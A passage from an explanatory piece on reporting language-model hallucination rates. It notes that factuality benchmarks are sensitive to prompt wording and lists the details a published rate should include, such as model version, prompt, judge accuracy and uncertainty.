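Prompt wording can have a similar effect. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompts for eight factuality benchmarks and found that the results were highly sensitive to the changes. A fixed prompt makes models easier to compare but hides this sensitivity.

### What a report of a hallucination rate should state

Stanford HAI found that developers of leading models rarely publish results on shared tests of factuality such as SimpleQA. When a developer or anyone else does publish a rate, readers need the following to interpret it:

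- **Model:** the exact version, its reasoning setting and the dates of the test.
- **Questions:** their number, source and benchmark version, how many are faulty, and whether anyone selected them because certain models had failed them. Public and private questions need separate scores.
- **Prompt:** the full wording, including any permission to decline or penalty for errors.
- **Evidence:** whether the model had a document or a search tool, and which one.
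- **Standard:** factuality or faithfulness, with the rules for true additions, hedged answers and partly correct answers.
- **Unit and denominator:** whether the rate counts claims or whole answers, and out of what total.
- **Outcomes:** the numbers of correct, partly correct, wrong and declined answers, from which readers can calculate the other rates for short questions.
- **Length:** the average length of long answers and, if the metric splits them, the number of claims in each.
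- **Judge:** its version and prompt, and its sensitivity and specificity on a human-labelled sample from each subject model.
- **Uncertainty:** the margin of error, including uncertainty about the judge, the number of runs and how often answers changed between them.
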